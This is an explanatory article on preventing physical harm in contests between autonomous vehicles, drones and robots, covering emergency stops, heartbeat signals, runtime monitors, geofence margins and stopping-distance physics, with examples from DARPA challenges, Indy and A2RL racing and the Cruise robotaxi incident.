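# Preventing physical harm when competing AI agents control real equipment

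## Which contests put autonomous machines in the same space, and who could be hurt?

Contests between autonomous machines put vehicles, aircraft or robots on a real course with no person steering them. The modern series began in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, offered a million dollars for the robot vehicle that could cross about 230 km of desert fastest. No vehicle got past the first 12 km. Organisers have since run such machines on streets, in mines and on Formula 1 circuits, often several at a time, and have had to find ways to stop them from hurting anyone.

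The competitor in most of these events is an AI agent, which is software that chooses its own actions towards a goal. In a race, those actions move a throttle, a steering rack or a set of rotors. Some agents run on a policy, a learned rule that turns what a machine senses into its next command. Others use more conventional engineering. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes racing software that computes a path around the track and past other cars, then follows it with a tracking controller. The software uses machine learning for narrower jobs, such as picking out rival cars in laser scans.

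### From the desert to six-car races

The desert races of 2004 and 2005 were closer to time trials than to driving in traffic. DARPA released the vehicles at intervals, and a human-driven chase vehicle, whose crew could stop the robot by radio, followed each one. *High-Speed Driverless Racing* (Gan and Labi, 2026) describes the 2005 course, which five vehicles finished, as a mix of tunnels, sharp turns and rugged terrain. In 2007 the Urban Challenge moved the robots onto the streets of a former air force base in California, where they had to merge, park and wait their turn at junctions. Six robots finished. DARPA says this was the first time autonomous vehicles had dealt with both manned and unmanned traffic in an urban setting. DARPA's later Subterranean Challenge sent fleets of walking robots, wheeled robots and drones underground to search for objects, one team at a time.

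Racing leagues put rival cars on the same track. In the Indy Autonomous Challenge, university teams write the software for identical single-seaters, which race two at a time. The cars alternate between attacking and defending in progressively harder rounds (Indy Autonomous Challenge, 2026). The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) races more cars at once, which raises the number of pairs that can collide from one with two cars to fifteen with six. Hoffmann and colleagues' team won the league's first four-car final in April 2024, and their university in Munich, TUM (2025), reported a second win in a six-car final over 20 laps. Five cars started when the league went to Imola, Italy, in September 2026.

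Student contests mostly avoid putting autonomous vehicles on the track together. *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (2022), a survey of the field, lists Formula Student cars and 110 kg karts as running one at a time, while 3.5 kg model cars race in pairs. It also lists Roborace, an earlier electric series with 1,200 kg cars, which held time trials with virtual objects that could not damage a car.

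| Contest | Years | Machine | Mass | Top speed | Moving at once | Nearest people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA desert races | 2004, 2005 | Converted off-road vehicles and trucks | Mostly 2–3 t; largest about 14 t | About 60 km/h (2005 winner) | Up to 23, released at intervals | Crews in chase vehicles |
| DARPA Urban Challenge | 2007 | Converted road cars, one military truck | Mostly 1.5–3 t | About 50 km/h | 11 robots, plus dozens of human-driven cars | Drivers in the same traffic |
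| DARPA Subterranean Challenge | 2018–2021 | Walking and wheeled robots, drones | Walking robots about 30–50 kg | About walking pace on the ground | One team's fleet | Staff outside the course |
| Student driverless racing | 2017– | Student-built cars and karts | Karts about 110 kg; cars vary | Low beside full-size racing cars | One | Students and marshals at the trackside |
| Indy Autonomous Challenge | 2021– | Dallara single-seater | 726 kg | 296 km/h | Two | Spectators in the stands, crews in the pits |
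| A2RL | 2024– | Dallara single-seater | About 690 kg | About 250 km/h | Up to six | Crews in the pits; a racing driver on track in 2024 |
| Drone racing | 2016– | Four-rotor drones | About 0.2–3 kg | 100 km/h or more | One to four | Spectators outside nets |
| Fighting robots | 1994– | Wheeled machines with weapons | Up to about 113 kg | Weapon edges up to about 400 km/h | Usually two | Crews behind clear plastic walls |
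| Humanoid games | 2025– | Two-legged robots | About 30–60 kg | About 17 km/h (average, 2025 sprint) | Two in a ring, several on a track | Operators beside the robots |

The Indy figures combine the first car's kerb weight, from Uncrewed Systems, with a speed record that the Indy Autonomous Challenge (2024) announced for the car's successor. The A2RL mass comes from Motor283's *UAE's ASPIRE redefines extreme autonomous sports*. People steer most fighting robots by radio and also steer many of the humanoids, so the last two rows are better evidence about fast, heavy machines near people than about what AI agents do.

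### Who was within reach

Most organisers have kept people out of the machines' area. Drones fly inside nets, robots fight in a sealed box, and driverless cars race on circuits that already had barriers. The recorded harm is therefore mainly damage to machines. A low injury count is good evidence that the barriers protect people, but almost no evidence of how the software would behave with a person in front of it.

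The separation was incomplete, though. The Urban Challenge put professional drivers in the same traffic as the robots. At A2RL's first event, a former Formula 1 driver shared the track with the driverless cars, according to The Race's *Everything we learned from the inaugural A2RL autonomous race*. *A2RL Vmax* (Klemp, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) presents sensor recordings from that season but excludes three teams' data from the standard release because road cars, presumably with people in them, were visible following the race cars.

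Staff come closer to the machines than the public does. Every race starts and ends in a pit lane, where Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, whose team races in A2RL, hold their car to low fixed limits because people may be present (*Mission Performance*, 2026). Spectators are further away, but organisers want them to see the action. An early rule set from the Indy Autonomous Challenge placed an obstacle-avoidance test on the straight directly in front of them. A2RL's Imola race was part of a public weekend with Formula 4 and GT racing (Al Zaabi, *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut*, 2026), and two of its five cars collided. The crowd's safety at such an event depends on the barriers and on how much energy a stray car could hit them with.

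### Why a physical contest is different

When two chess programs compete, the worst possible move loses a game, and the operator can start another. A moving machine carries kinetic energy, which has to go somewhere when the machine hits something. The amount is

E = ½mv²

where m is the mass in kilograms, v the speed in metres per second and E the energy in joules. Take a small racing drone of 220 grams at 22 m/s, and an A2RL car of 690 kg at 250 km/h, which is 69.4 m/s:

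- Drone: ½ × 0.22 × 22² ≈ 53 joules
- Car: ½ × 690 × 69.4² ≈ 1,660,000 joules

The car carries about 31,000 times as much kinetic energy as the drone. Its greater mass accounts for a factor of roughly 3,100 and its higher speed for a factor of ten. Ignoring air resistance, the drone's impact is equivalent to a fall from 25 metres and the car's to a fall from about 245 metres. The drone can still injure a face, particularly with its rotors turning, but a net will stop it.

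A machine's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so slowing it down reduces that energy far more than lightening it does. A2RL's *EAV-25*, a description of the league's 2025 car, reports a weight saving of around 50 kg, which cuts the car's energy at any given speed by about 7 per cent. After an incident, the league's officials can order every car to slow to 80 km/h, which removes about 90 per cent of the energy of a car travelling at 250 km/h.

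Stopping a machine makes it safer for whatever is ahead of it but can make it much more dangerous for whatever is coming up behind, because the energy of a collision depends on the difference in speed, Δv. If two equal cars of mass m hit nose to tail and stay together, the energy that goes into crushing them is ¼m(Δv)². For two 690 kg cars doing 250 and 240 km/h, that is about 1,300 joules. If the car in front has stopped and the other is still doing 250 km/h, it is about 830,000 joules, or 625 times as much.

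During a 2024 final at Indianapolis, one autonomous car lost its satellite positioning on the way into a corner and brought itself to a stop from 145 mph (233 km/h). Its rival was 25 metres behind, less than four tenths of a second at that speed. According to the Indy Autonomous Challenge, the following car's software detected the change and stopped the car without contact. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) describes a slower problem, in which A2RL cars stopped on the track when another came close and others queued behind them, unable to get past.

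Other cars keep moving while the software computes. Klemp and colleagues point out that a rival car can move several metres during a 50-millisecond delay between detections; at 250 km/h the distance is about 3.5 metres. A bad action also can't be undone. A crash can scatter debris that makes a corner slippery, so the next car has less grip than its software learned to predict. Even driving cautiously after an incident changes a car's condition. Lambertini and colleagues note that tyres cool while cars circulate slowly, so their software limits the car's performance according to tyre temperature when racing resumes.

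### Three layers of control

Three things can restrain a machine in a contest: the contestant's own software, safety equipment that the software cannot switch off, and officials with authority over every machine. They fail in different ways, so they are worth considering separately.

Contestants' software usually contains a good deal of safety engineering. Hoffmann and colleagues' car plans an emergency path alongside its normal one, monitors the health of each software module, and passes every command through a gate that can overwrite it in a severe emergency. Lambertini and colleagues' program divides the circuit into sectors and checks measures such as how far the car has strayed from its planned path. If the car strays by more than a metre in a corner, the program lowers its demands on the car there on the next lap. If the relevant measures stay below 90 per cent of their limits, it generally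 raises them. The same code therefore serves both safety and speed. The people who set the thresholds also want to win, and Hoffmann and colleagues say that racing penalises excessive caution.

Independent safety equipment is meant to take that judgement away from the contestant. An emergency stop is a command or switch that halts a machine whatever its own software is doing. An interlock prevents a dangerous action unless a set condition is met. For example, a microwave oven can't run unless its door is closed. For a robot, the condition might be that a gate is closed. A geofence is a boundary set in coordinates that triggers a limit or a stop when a machine nears or crosses it.

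A device's name does not show which layer it belongs to. Lambertini and colleagues' pit-lane limit works as a geofence, since the car's position triggers it, but it runs inside the team's own program and would fail if that program failed. The gate in Hoffmann and colleagues' car can overrule the controller, but it has the same weakness because the same team wrote both. A safeguard is independent only if it would still work when the contestant's computer froze or sent nonsense.

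In A2RL, race control (the officials who direct all the machines in a contest) sends digital flags to the cars. Lambertini and colleagues describe three of these flags. One starts the slow opening laps, with the leader held to 100 km/h. A green flag lifts the speed limit and permits overtaking, and a yellow flag imposes a limit of 80 km/h. The Indy series works similarly. *HALO* (2025), a paper on safety architecture for its cars, explains that flags reach each car over a radio network and that the software must obey them at all times. It also explains that teams may not send active control commands during a race, which leaves the engineers who understand a car best with little power over it.

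Race control has more power, but a flag works only if the car's software acts on it. In Hoffmann and colleagues' car, part of the team's software receives the flag and translates it into instructions such as a speed limit or a ban on overtaking. If that software has crashed or misjudged where the car is, a yellow flag may have no effect on the car. Officials can then slow every other car, but to stop the one that caused the trouble, they need a method that bypasses its software.

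## How is a competing machine stopped when its own software fails?

Most contests require a switch between the machine's computer and the parts that make it move. When the switch opens, the throttle closes and the brakes come on, whatever the computer commands. A person can open the switch with a button on the machine or by radio, and electronics that detect a fault can also open it. The hard parts are making the switch work when other parts have broken and then deciding when the machine may move again.

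### From the button to the brakes

A circuit that one team drew up for DARPA's 2004 desert race is simple enough to follow from start to finish. Nagle (2003), in *Emergency stop system*, lists three triggers: large red buttons on the vehicle, a radio receiver and the vehicle's own computer. All three have to keep their part of the circuit closed for the computer to drive. If any of them opens it, a relay (a switch that a small current holds in place) drops out, with these results:

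- The throttle's electromagnet loses power, so the throttle falls back to idle.
- The relay breaks the ignition circuit, which stops the engine.
- The relay connects the battery straight to the actuator that presses the brakes. The actuator keeps pressing until a switch registers full brake pressure.

Once the relay has dropped out, the computer plays no part in stopping the vehicle. The relay also needs current to stay in the driving position, so a broken wire or a dead receiver stops the vehicle too. Engineers call this failing safe. The brakes don't fail safe, though, because they need the battery. If the battery connection broke, the engine would stop and the vehicle would coast. Nagle noted that the relay, actuator, pressure switch and circuit breaker had no backups, and that the team still had to work out whether this was good enough.

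Storing the braking energy in advance removes that weakness. The research vehicle in *OpenPodcar2* (2026) has a brake on its motor that engages when the current stops. Formula Student's 2024 rules require driverless cars to have an emergency brake that runs on mechanically stored energy, such as compressed air, and engages if the electrical power fails. A radio remote control also triggers this brake. Braking must begin within 0.2 seconds, and the deceleration must average at least 8 m/s², a little under the acceleration of gravity.

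Small machines often lack a full emergency stop. *AutoRally* (2018) describes a model-scale car in which a relay cuts the throttle signal when radio contact fails, but does not cut power to the motor. The car's designers acknowledge that this is not a true emergency stop, which would have been too large, costly and power-hungry to fit. If the motor's speed controller jams on, cutting the throttle signal may not stop the car.

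Cutting a signal can cause movement. In the vehicle that *OpenPodcar* (2022) describes, the speed command is a voltage between 0 and 5 volts, and about 2.5 volts means standing still, so zero volts is not a command to stop. The standstill point can also drift as the battery runs down, which may set the vehicle moving without a command. The vehicle's designers added a relay at the ignition switch that cuts out whenever it stops receiving its own signals, even if the safety system itself has failed.

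### Who holds the button

Before its first race, DARPA told teams in the April 2003 version of its *Rules* that they no longer had to develop an emergency stop, because the agency would supply and operate one for all of them. A receiver on each vehicle had two outputs, one for each level of stop, later called pause and disable.

A pause relied on the contestant's software, running on the vehicle's own computer, to bring the vehicle to a halt. Everything stayed switched on, and the vehicle could continue when officials lifted the signal. A disable, which did not rely on that software, shut down the engine and as many other systems as necessary to end the run. DARPA preferred the disable to latch, so that nobody could reverse it by radio and someone would have to reset a switch on the vehicle. The agency expected to use it only if a pause failed or a vehicle was out of the race.

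DARPA also planned to start the vehicles through the stop link, so a vehicle would not set off until officials released it. Before moving, each vehicle had to flash a light and sound a warning for five seconds, at a volume of at least 119 decibels ten feet in front of it. Both had to turn off once an emergency stop had halted the vehicle, so anyone approaching a silent, unlit vehicle could assume that its emergency stop was engaged, provided that the warning devices worked. Each vehicle also had a stop button that a person could press while keeping pace with it on foot, with instructions in English and Spanish.

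Officials used the pause to manage traffic. During the 2004 race, they paused one vehicle so that a wrecker could pass. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), the vehicle then got stuck on a football-sized rock when it tried to resume. In the 2007 city race, a German team loaded its car's first mission while the car was paused, and the car planned a route before setting off about half an hour later. *Caroline* (2014) reports that the chase vehicle's crew paused the car after about 2.5 km, and officials brought two team members out to it.

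In the Subterranean Challenge, both the teams and the organiser, DARPA, provided ways to stop a robot. Each team had to fit its own wireless stop and buttons on the robot. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) added a second wireless stop, using a nine-gram receiver that DARPA supplied for every robot heavier than half a kilogram. When the receiver got a stop signal, it raised the voltage on one pin and held it there, and the robot had to halt within 30 seconds.

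DARPA intended this stop for the end of the run, when its staff had to walk in and collect the machines. Thirty seconds is far too long to prevent a collision, because a robot moving at 1.5 m/s could travel 45 metres in that time. DARPA also let teams read the pin by any method, including through the robot's main computer. If that computer had frozen, the stop signal would have no effect. Staff would then have to rely on the team's own wireless stop or walk up and press the button on a robot that could still move.

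Ketchum, a competitor, recalls in *Crawler E-stop* that his team built its own emergency stop after the one it had planned to use could not arrive in time. He considers it one of the robot's rougher systems because the team made it so quickly, but he says it works well. He planned to reuse the design on later robots without DARPA's part of it.

DARPA's *DTC E Stop Guide* applied the same 30-second limit to the Triage Challenge, a newer contest in which robots find and assess casualties. DARPA (2026) has since added guidance that the stop should halt a ground robot's movement without powering it down. This may be so that the robot can keep its data and hold its position, but anyone who approaches it then relies on more of its electronics working correctly.

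Slower machines can more easily meet strict rules about stopping. The Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition (IGVC) is a student contest for vehicles that drive around obstacles on grass at no more than 5 mph (8 km/h). IGVC's *Official Competition Details, Rules and Format* (2019), written for the 2020 event, requires a red stop button and a radio stop, and software may not control either one. The button must be at the centre rear of the vehicle, between two and four feet off the ground. The radio stop must work from at least 100 feet (30 metres) away. A vehicle at top speed takes nearly 14 seconds to cover that distance, so the judge holding the transmitter has some time to react. Judges test both stops while the vehicle is driving itself. They also require a hardware speed limiter, which nobody may change after the test.

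The European Land Robot Trial (ELROB) *Concept & Rules* (2025), a draft for the 2026 event, requires a member of the competing team to walk with the vehicle and carry its radio stop. The stop has to latch, and the brakes have to hold the vehicle even on a slope. In an emergency, the team member must press the stop without waiting for permission, and officials can order a stop at any time. If a vehicle doesn't respond, the organisers will stop it by other means, even if that damages it.

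Every press lowers the team's score, and too many can end the trial, so the person best placed to see danger has a reason to hesitate. IGVC has a similar penalty, taking ten feet off a team's result if the team stops its own vehicle, but nothing if a judge stops it. The judges carry the transmitter, so the decision rests mainly with people who lose no points by stopping a vehicle. That seems better, although a walking team member may well be closer to the vehicle and know it better.

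An operator may also be unable to see what the machine is about to hit. RoboCupRescue (2026), a contest for rescue robots weighing up to 80 kg, requires an emergency stop on every robot but forbids the operator to watch the robot during a trial. The operator has to rely on the robot's sensors, as if the robot were inside a collapsed building. Someone else at the arena has to be ready to press the emergency stop, because the operator may not know that anybody is nearby.

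### Why losing the signal has to stop the machine

A radio stop that works only when a message arrives will fail if the radio fails, and a crash or a flat battery may disable the receiver just when somebody needs it. A safer design has the operator's equipment send a signal at regular intervals that allows the machine to keep going. This signal is called a heartbeat, and the machine treats its absence as a fault and stops.

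The same method can check a computer. On the vehicle in *OpenPodcar*, a small separate controller shuts down the motors unless it receives a correctly formatted, time-stamped command within a tenth of a second. The time stamp helps because a frozen program can leave its last message repeating, and a controller that checked only for incoming messages would accept it. The main software must also check that it is working properly before it sends each message.

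A remote stop can be inexpensive. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 50 kg rescue robot with a remote stop that cost about €83 in materials. The faster a machine moves, the less time its stop can safely wait for a missing heartbeat. In 300 milliseconds, this robot would travel 45 centimetres at its top speed of 1.5 m/s, while a racing car at 70 m/s would travel 21 metres.

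A person can also be part of a heartbeat. In *OpenPodcar2*, the experimenter holds a trigger throughout each run of the vehicle, and releasing it cuts power to the drive motor. This dead man's handle works even if the experimenter trips or faints. It is wired to the vehicle, which avoids radio problems but means the experimenter has to ride in the vehicle or walk beside it. A second stop activates when the software network is lost and can shut the vehicle down more gently, as long as the low-level electronics still work.

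The Subterranean Challenge receiver changed its output only when a stop message arrived, so a robot out of radio range kept going. An unplugged receiver would have given much the same signal as a working one that had received no stop message. The design accepted this risk because rock blocks radio, and a robot that stopped whenever it lost contact could hardly have explored anything underground. That was reasonable for slow robots on a course that staff entered only after the run, but it would not be reasonable with people nearby or at racing speed.

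The IGVC and ELROB rules both set out what the wireless stop must do when someone triggers it, but neither requires the vehicle to stop if the radio link is lost. A careful team will build that in anyway. A judge who presses the button at the start line can't tell from that test whether the vehicle would also stop if the transmitter's battery died.

Even a perfect heartbeat shows only that a program can still send heartbeats. The program may be sending them while it steers the machine towards a wall.

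### Monitoring a racing car from the inside

To catch faults of that kind, engineers add a runtime monitor, which is software that checks another program while it runs and limits or replaces its output when a check fails. *HALO* describes a set of monitors that a University of Virginia group built for its car in the Indy Autonomous Challenge. The group sorted faults into three types and estimated how often each would occur:

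- **Node health:** one of the car's programs, or nodes, crashes or freezes. The group expected this no more than once a season, but a crash was likely without immediate action.
- **Data health:** information from a sensor or radio is wrong, late or missing. This could happen every week, and usually left the car controllable.
- **Behavioural safety:** the data are sound and every program is running, but the car does something unsafe, such as ignoring a flag or cutting in too soon after overtaking. The group rated this as something that could happen on every outing and could cause a crash.

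These are engineering judgements, not measured accident rates. They still show why an emergency stop and a heartbeat are not enough, because the group estimates that the most common dangerous fault is one in which nothing has broken.

Some protections work without diagnosing the fault. The car's steering program limits how far it can turn the steering column in either direction, according to speed. Up to 35 mph (56 km/h), the limit is 24 degrees. It then falls steadily to 10 degrees at 100 mph (161 km/h) and stays there. A faulty command for full lock at high speed therefore produces a much smaller turn, whatever caused the fault. The limit doesn't block mistaken commands for smaller turns, such as one of eight degrees.

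Satellite receivers update the car's position 20 times a second, and at 150 mph the car covers more than three metres between updates. A program combines those readings with wheel speed and data from motion sensors to estimate the position 100 times a second. The car normally uses these faster estimates. If their estimated error passes a threshold equivalent to 35 centimetres, a monitor switches to the more accurate of the two satellite receivers, and the car slows down to suit the less frequent updates. The group judged that with an error above 35 centimetres, the car might hit a wall or be in the wrong lane while overtaking.

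If both position and backup fail, the car makes a safe stop, a controlled halt that a machine makes by itself when it detects a fault or receives a stop signal. The group calls its version a graceful stop. Lost communications trigger it too, after a delay that depends on what has gone missing:

| What the car stops receiving | Delay before it starts to stop | Distance at 40 m/s | Distance at 70 m/s |
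|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from race control | 25 s | 1,000 m | 1,750 m |
| Heartbeat from the team's pit computer | 10 s | 400 m | 700 m |
| Satellite position | 0.5 s | 20 m | 35 m |

The delays are long because the car passes through gaps in radio coverage on each lap, sometimes for several seconds. With a half-second limit, it would keep stopping unnecessarily. However, the long delays mean a car could travel a kilometre or more out of race control's reach before reacting. Having different routes for the stop signal makes this less serious, since the pit computer may still have contact when race control does not. The group also accepted that, without flags, the car would stop even if it was alone on the track and could have continued safely.

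### When the stopping program has failed as well

A graceful stop sets the target speed to zero and lets the normal speed controller do the braking. This is gentle, but it requires several programs to be working. One monitor therefore checks for heartbeat signals from the important programs and switches to a cruder method if a program it needs has failed. If the program that coordinates the stop has failed, the monitor itself sends the speed controller a target of zero. If the speed controller has failed, the monitor sends a moderate braking command to the program that passes commands to the hardware.

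If that last program has also failed, the monitor cannot reach the brakes, and the only remedy left is to shut off the engine by radio from race control or the pits. The low-level electronics also shut off the engine if they stop receiving a heartbeat signal from the software above them. This automatic shutdown best meets the test of independence because it still works if the main computer freezes.

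*HALO* treats a full emergency stop, which locks the brakes and shuts off the engine, as a very risky last resort, because a car with locked wheels can lose its grip and spin. Using it for every failure would be simpler, but a safe stop keeps the car steerable, which at racing speed may determine whether it stops on the track or hits a wall.

In one of three track recordings the group used to illustrate the system, the faster position estimate became unreliable. Its error measure rose to 0.12385 square metres, just over the limit of 0.1225, which corresponds to an error of about 35 centimetres. The satellite reading's error measure was 0.000069 square metres, equivalent to about eight millimetres. The monitor switched to the satellite reading, and the car kept driving.

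In another recording, the program that chooses between position sources crashed. The health monitor waited half a second in case the heartbeat was just late, then supplied position data itself. When the program providing the position also crashed, the monitor ordered a graceful stop.

The remaining case came from an overtaking attempt. The rules required the car to be at least 30 metres ahead before it moved back across its rival's path. Its sensors repeatedly missed the rival or placed it safely behind when it was still in front. If the car had acted on a single reading, it would have pulled across too early. The monitor instead required a minimum number of the most recent distance readings to agree. It could not authorise the move until 470 seconds into the recording, when the readings consistently placed the rival about 53 metres behind.

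This is decent evidence that the mechanisms work as designed on a real car, but it doesn't show how much safer they make the car. The builders had too little track time to test each part rigorously, and they chose three cases in which the system succeeded. They don't report how many false alarms or missed faults there were. The design also assumes that the monitors themselves work. Two of them check each other's heartbeats, but a monitor that is running but wrong could still let a fault through.

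### How far the car travels before it stops

Every delay in detecting a fault adds to the distance a machine needs to stop. Suppose that it is travelling at speed v when the fault occurs, and that t seconds pass before the brakes act. It covers a distance of v·t in that time. The brakes then slow it at a constant rate a, which for a car of mass m takes a force of ma. Over a braking distance s, that force has to remove all the kinetic energy:

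mas = ½mv², so s = v²/(2a)

The mass cancels out. Adding the two parts gives the total stopping distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Take a racing car at 70 m/s (252 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking of 15 m/s²:

- Before braking: 70 × 0.5 = 35 metres
- While braking: 70² ÷ (2 × 15) ≈ 163 metres
- Total: about 198 metres, in just over five seconds

At half the speed, the total stopping distance is about 58 metres, less than a third as much. Each extra second of delay at 70 m/s adds 70 metres, however good the brakes are. If the car loses its link to the pits and waits the full ten seconds before reacting, it travels 700 metres before it starts to brake and about 863 metres in all.

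Shutting off the engine is a poor substitute for braking. By the same formula, if the car coasted and slowed at an average of 3 m/s², it would need more than 800 metres to stop. These figures are planning estimates, because real cars don't slow at a constant rate. Air resistance and the downforce that presses the tyres onto the track both fade as speed falls. Formula Student's inspectors trigger the remote stop at 40 km/h and allow ten metres, which closely matches the formula's result of 9.9 metres for a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 8 m/s².

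### When stopping is the wrong response

Some machines can still cause harm after they stop or lose power, so their safe state is more specific than having no power. Racing cars have hit others that had slowed or stopped. A drone that cuts its motors falls on whatever is below. On a slope, a vehicle that loses drive power without applying its brakes may roll away, which is why ELROB requires brakes that hold.

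The right response can also depend on things the machine can no longer detect. If the laser scanners on the Virginia group's car stop sending data, the car can't reliably detect obstacles. The health monitor then alerts the person at the pit computer rather than stopping the car automatically. That person may let the car continue if it is alone on the track, but may need to stop it if another car is there. Leaving the decision to a person is sensible as long as they have a clear view and a working radio link.

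A road accident showed what can happen when software makes such a choice based on a wrong assessment of events. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) before its final stop. She survived with serious injuries.

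Cruise and its owner, General Motors, commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Drawing on a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, the firm reported in January 2024 that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after such an impact. In November 2023, Cruise filed a recall of 950 cars with the US road safety regulator and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash of this kind.

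Pulling over is often a good idea, because a car standing in a traffic lane may get hit or block an ambulance. It was disastrous here because the car had no reliable information about where the pedestrian was. A fail-safe brake would not have prevented this, because the brakes did stop the car, but the software that had misclassified the collision could still release them.

The decision to restart therefore needs as much protection as the decision to stop. The Virginia group's car can resume by itself after five seconds without a stop request, which the group considered long enough for the fault to have cleared. That rule is reasonable for a brief loss of satellite signal but poor after a collision, when someone could be under the car even if no fault is reported. Officials controlled the restart after a DARPA pause, and ELROB requires an official's agreement before a vehicle moves again.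 After any contact, the safer default is to keep the machine stopped until someone has looked at it, while race control slows or stops everything that could run into it.

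## How are competing machines kept inside a permitted area?

An emergency stop helps only if a person or program notices in time that a machine is going the wrong way, so organisers also limit where machines may go. Some limits are lists of coordinates, which a program compares with the machine's position. Others are physical barriers made of concrete, netting or plastic. Coordinates can mark out 230 km of desert at almost no cost, but they cannot hold a machine back.

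### Boundaries drawn in coordinates

DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* for the 2004 desert race defined the course in a text file that teams would receive two hours before the start. The file listed waypoints by latitude and longitude, with an offset in feet and, on some stretches, a speed limit. Vehicles had to stay within the offset on either side of a straight line from each waypoint to the next. The boundary also curved around each waypoint at the same distance, which closed the gaps at bends.

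A program can check a vehicle's position P against the stretch between waypoints A and B in two steps:

k = (P − A)·(B − A) / |B − A|², with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any above 1 cut to 1

distance = |P − (A + k(B − A))|

Here k is the fraction of the stretch that the vehicle has covered, and it is used to find the nearest point on the track line. If the vehicle is farther from that point than the offset, it is outside that stretch. If it is outside every stretch, it has left the course.

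The corridor could be as narrow as ten feet (3.05 metres), which left a two-metre-wide vehicle about half a metre of room on each side. The file gave positions to a thousandth of a minute of arc, or about 1.85 metres from north to south, so rounding alone could shift a waypoint by more than 90 centimetres. DARPA warned that some stretches might be narrower than the accuracy of satellite positioning and that vehicles would need other sensors to stay on the route. ELROB lists its waypoints to the nearest centimetre but also warns that satellite positioning alone will not be enough.

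Only the team's own program kept a desert vehicle in its corridor. Crossing the boundary meant an emergency stop and disqualification, but an official had to notice the crossing and send the stop command.

The pit lane at Indianapolis has a similar boundary for speed. The Indy Autonomous Challenge's *Final Competition Rule Set* limits cars to 60 mph (97 km/h) in the pit lane and to 30 mph in a slow zone beside the pit boxes in use. The zone is about 390 metres long, and the coordinates of its ends are given to a millionth of a degree. It starts before the boxes, so a car that brakes slightly late should still be down to 30 mph by the time it reaches people. Like the pit-lane limit in Lambertini and colleagues' car, the slow zone depends on the team's software working correctly.

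### Where the trigger line has to go

A geofence that reacted only when a machine reached the true limit would react too late. The trigger line has to lie inside the limit by at least the stopping distance plus the possible position error, e:

margin = v·t + v²/(2a) + e

The first two terms are the stopping distance from the previous section, with speed v, delay t and braking a. Take a drone flying straight at the boundary at 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, braking of 8 m/s² and a position error of up to 3 metres:

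- Before braking: 20 × 0.3 = 6 metres
- While braking: 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres
- Position error: 3 metres
- Total margin: 34 metres

On a field 100 metres wide, margins of 34 metres on both sides would leave a strip only 32 metres wide. At 10 m/s the margin shrinks to about 12 metres and the strip grows to about 75. A better fence therefore lowers the permitted speed as the boundary gets closer. At a distance D from the boundary, the highest safe speed is

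v = √(a²t² + 2a(D − e)) − at

For the same drone 15 metres from the boundary, that gives 11.7 m/s.

The allowance for position error has to cover large errors as well as typical ones. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, the drone will be at least a metre closer to the boundary than its estimate about 16 per cent of the time, and at least three metres closer about 0.1 per cent of the time. The desert corridor had only half a metre to spare and the position error was a metre or more, so it had no room for a trigger line with this allowance.

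Drones also need a height limit, which ELROB sets at 30 metres above the ground. Many drones estimate height from air pressure, which falls by about one hectopascal for every eight metres of climb near sea level. If the weather changes the pressure by one hectopascal during a flight, the enforced limit will be wrong by about eight metres. Sloping ground adds another error if the drone measures height from its take-off point.

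The margin also depends on what the drone does at the fence. Autopilots can usually make it hover, land or fly back. Cutting the motors is more certain if the autopilot is faulty, but a drone that loses power at a height of 30 metres takes about 2.5 seconds to fall and, at 20 m/s, could travel 49 metres sideways, ignoring air resistance. That is nearly twice the distance it needs to brake, so a fence that relies on cutting the motors needs a wider empty strip around it.

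### A wrong position moves the fence

A geofence compares the machine's estimated position with the boundary, because it has no access to the true position. An error in that estimate shifts the effective boundary by the same amount. Suppose the drone's satellite receiver places it 12 metres further inside the field than it really is. The geofence then triggers 12 metres late, when the drone is 22 metres from the boundary instead of 34. The drone needs 31 metres to stop, so it ends up 9 metres outside the boundary while its own records show it inside.

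Adding a second check doesn't help if it uses the same position estimate as the first. If that estimate is wrong, the steering program, the geofence and the log can all have the car in the same wrong place. Two receivers on one car are better, since one may fail alone, but they can share a fault. Racing cars get centimetre-level positions by using corrections from a fixed receiver at a known location. If someone enters that location with a two-metre error, the calculated position of every car that uses the corrections will be two metres off in the same direction. A laser scanner that measures the distance to a wall would reveal the mistake, and so would an official's camera.

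The Virginia group's car slows down or stops when its position becomes too uncertain, but the Indy Autonomous Challenge rules give teams little reason to stop. A team whose run is interrupted may get another attempt if a receiver fails or the corrections are lost for long enough, but not for inaccurate measurements alone. It can ask to continue after a safe stop, but the car will have lost its speed. Without this rule, any team could blame a slow lap on its receiver, but the rule also gives teams a reason to set their cars to tolerate more uncertainty.

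### Boundaries made of material

A wall can stop a car even if the car's software is wrong about where the car is. DARPA allowed for concrete barriers or plastic snow fencing along the edge of the desert course in areas of particular concern for safety or the environment. Snow fencing makes the edge easier for sensors to detect, but it won't stop a two-tonne vehicle. A concrete barrier may, if it is high and heavy enough for the vehicle and the angle of impact, though Caltech's robot van crossed one in the 2005 race.

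The angle matters because a wall has to absorb only the motion directed into it. For a car that hits at an angle θ to the wall, the energy of that motion is

E = ½m(v sin θ)²

An A2RL car travelling at 250 km/h has 1.66 million joules of kinetic energy. If it hits a wall at 15 degrees, only about 111,000 joules are directed into the wall, compared with about 415,000 at 30 degrees and the full amount head-on. Walls alongside the track therefore have to withstand less energy than a wall across the end of a straight. At Indianapolis, steel tubes backed by foam stand in front of the concrete in the corners and give way on impact, which spreads the force over a longer time. The car may then slide back across the track, so the barrier protects spectators better than it protects other cars.

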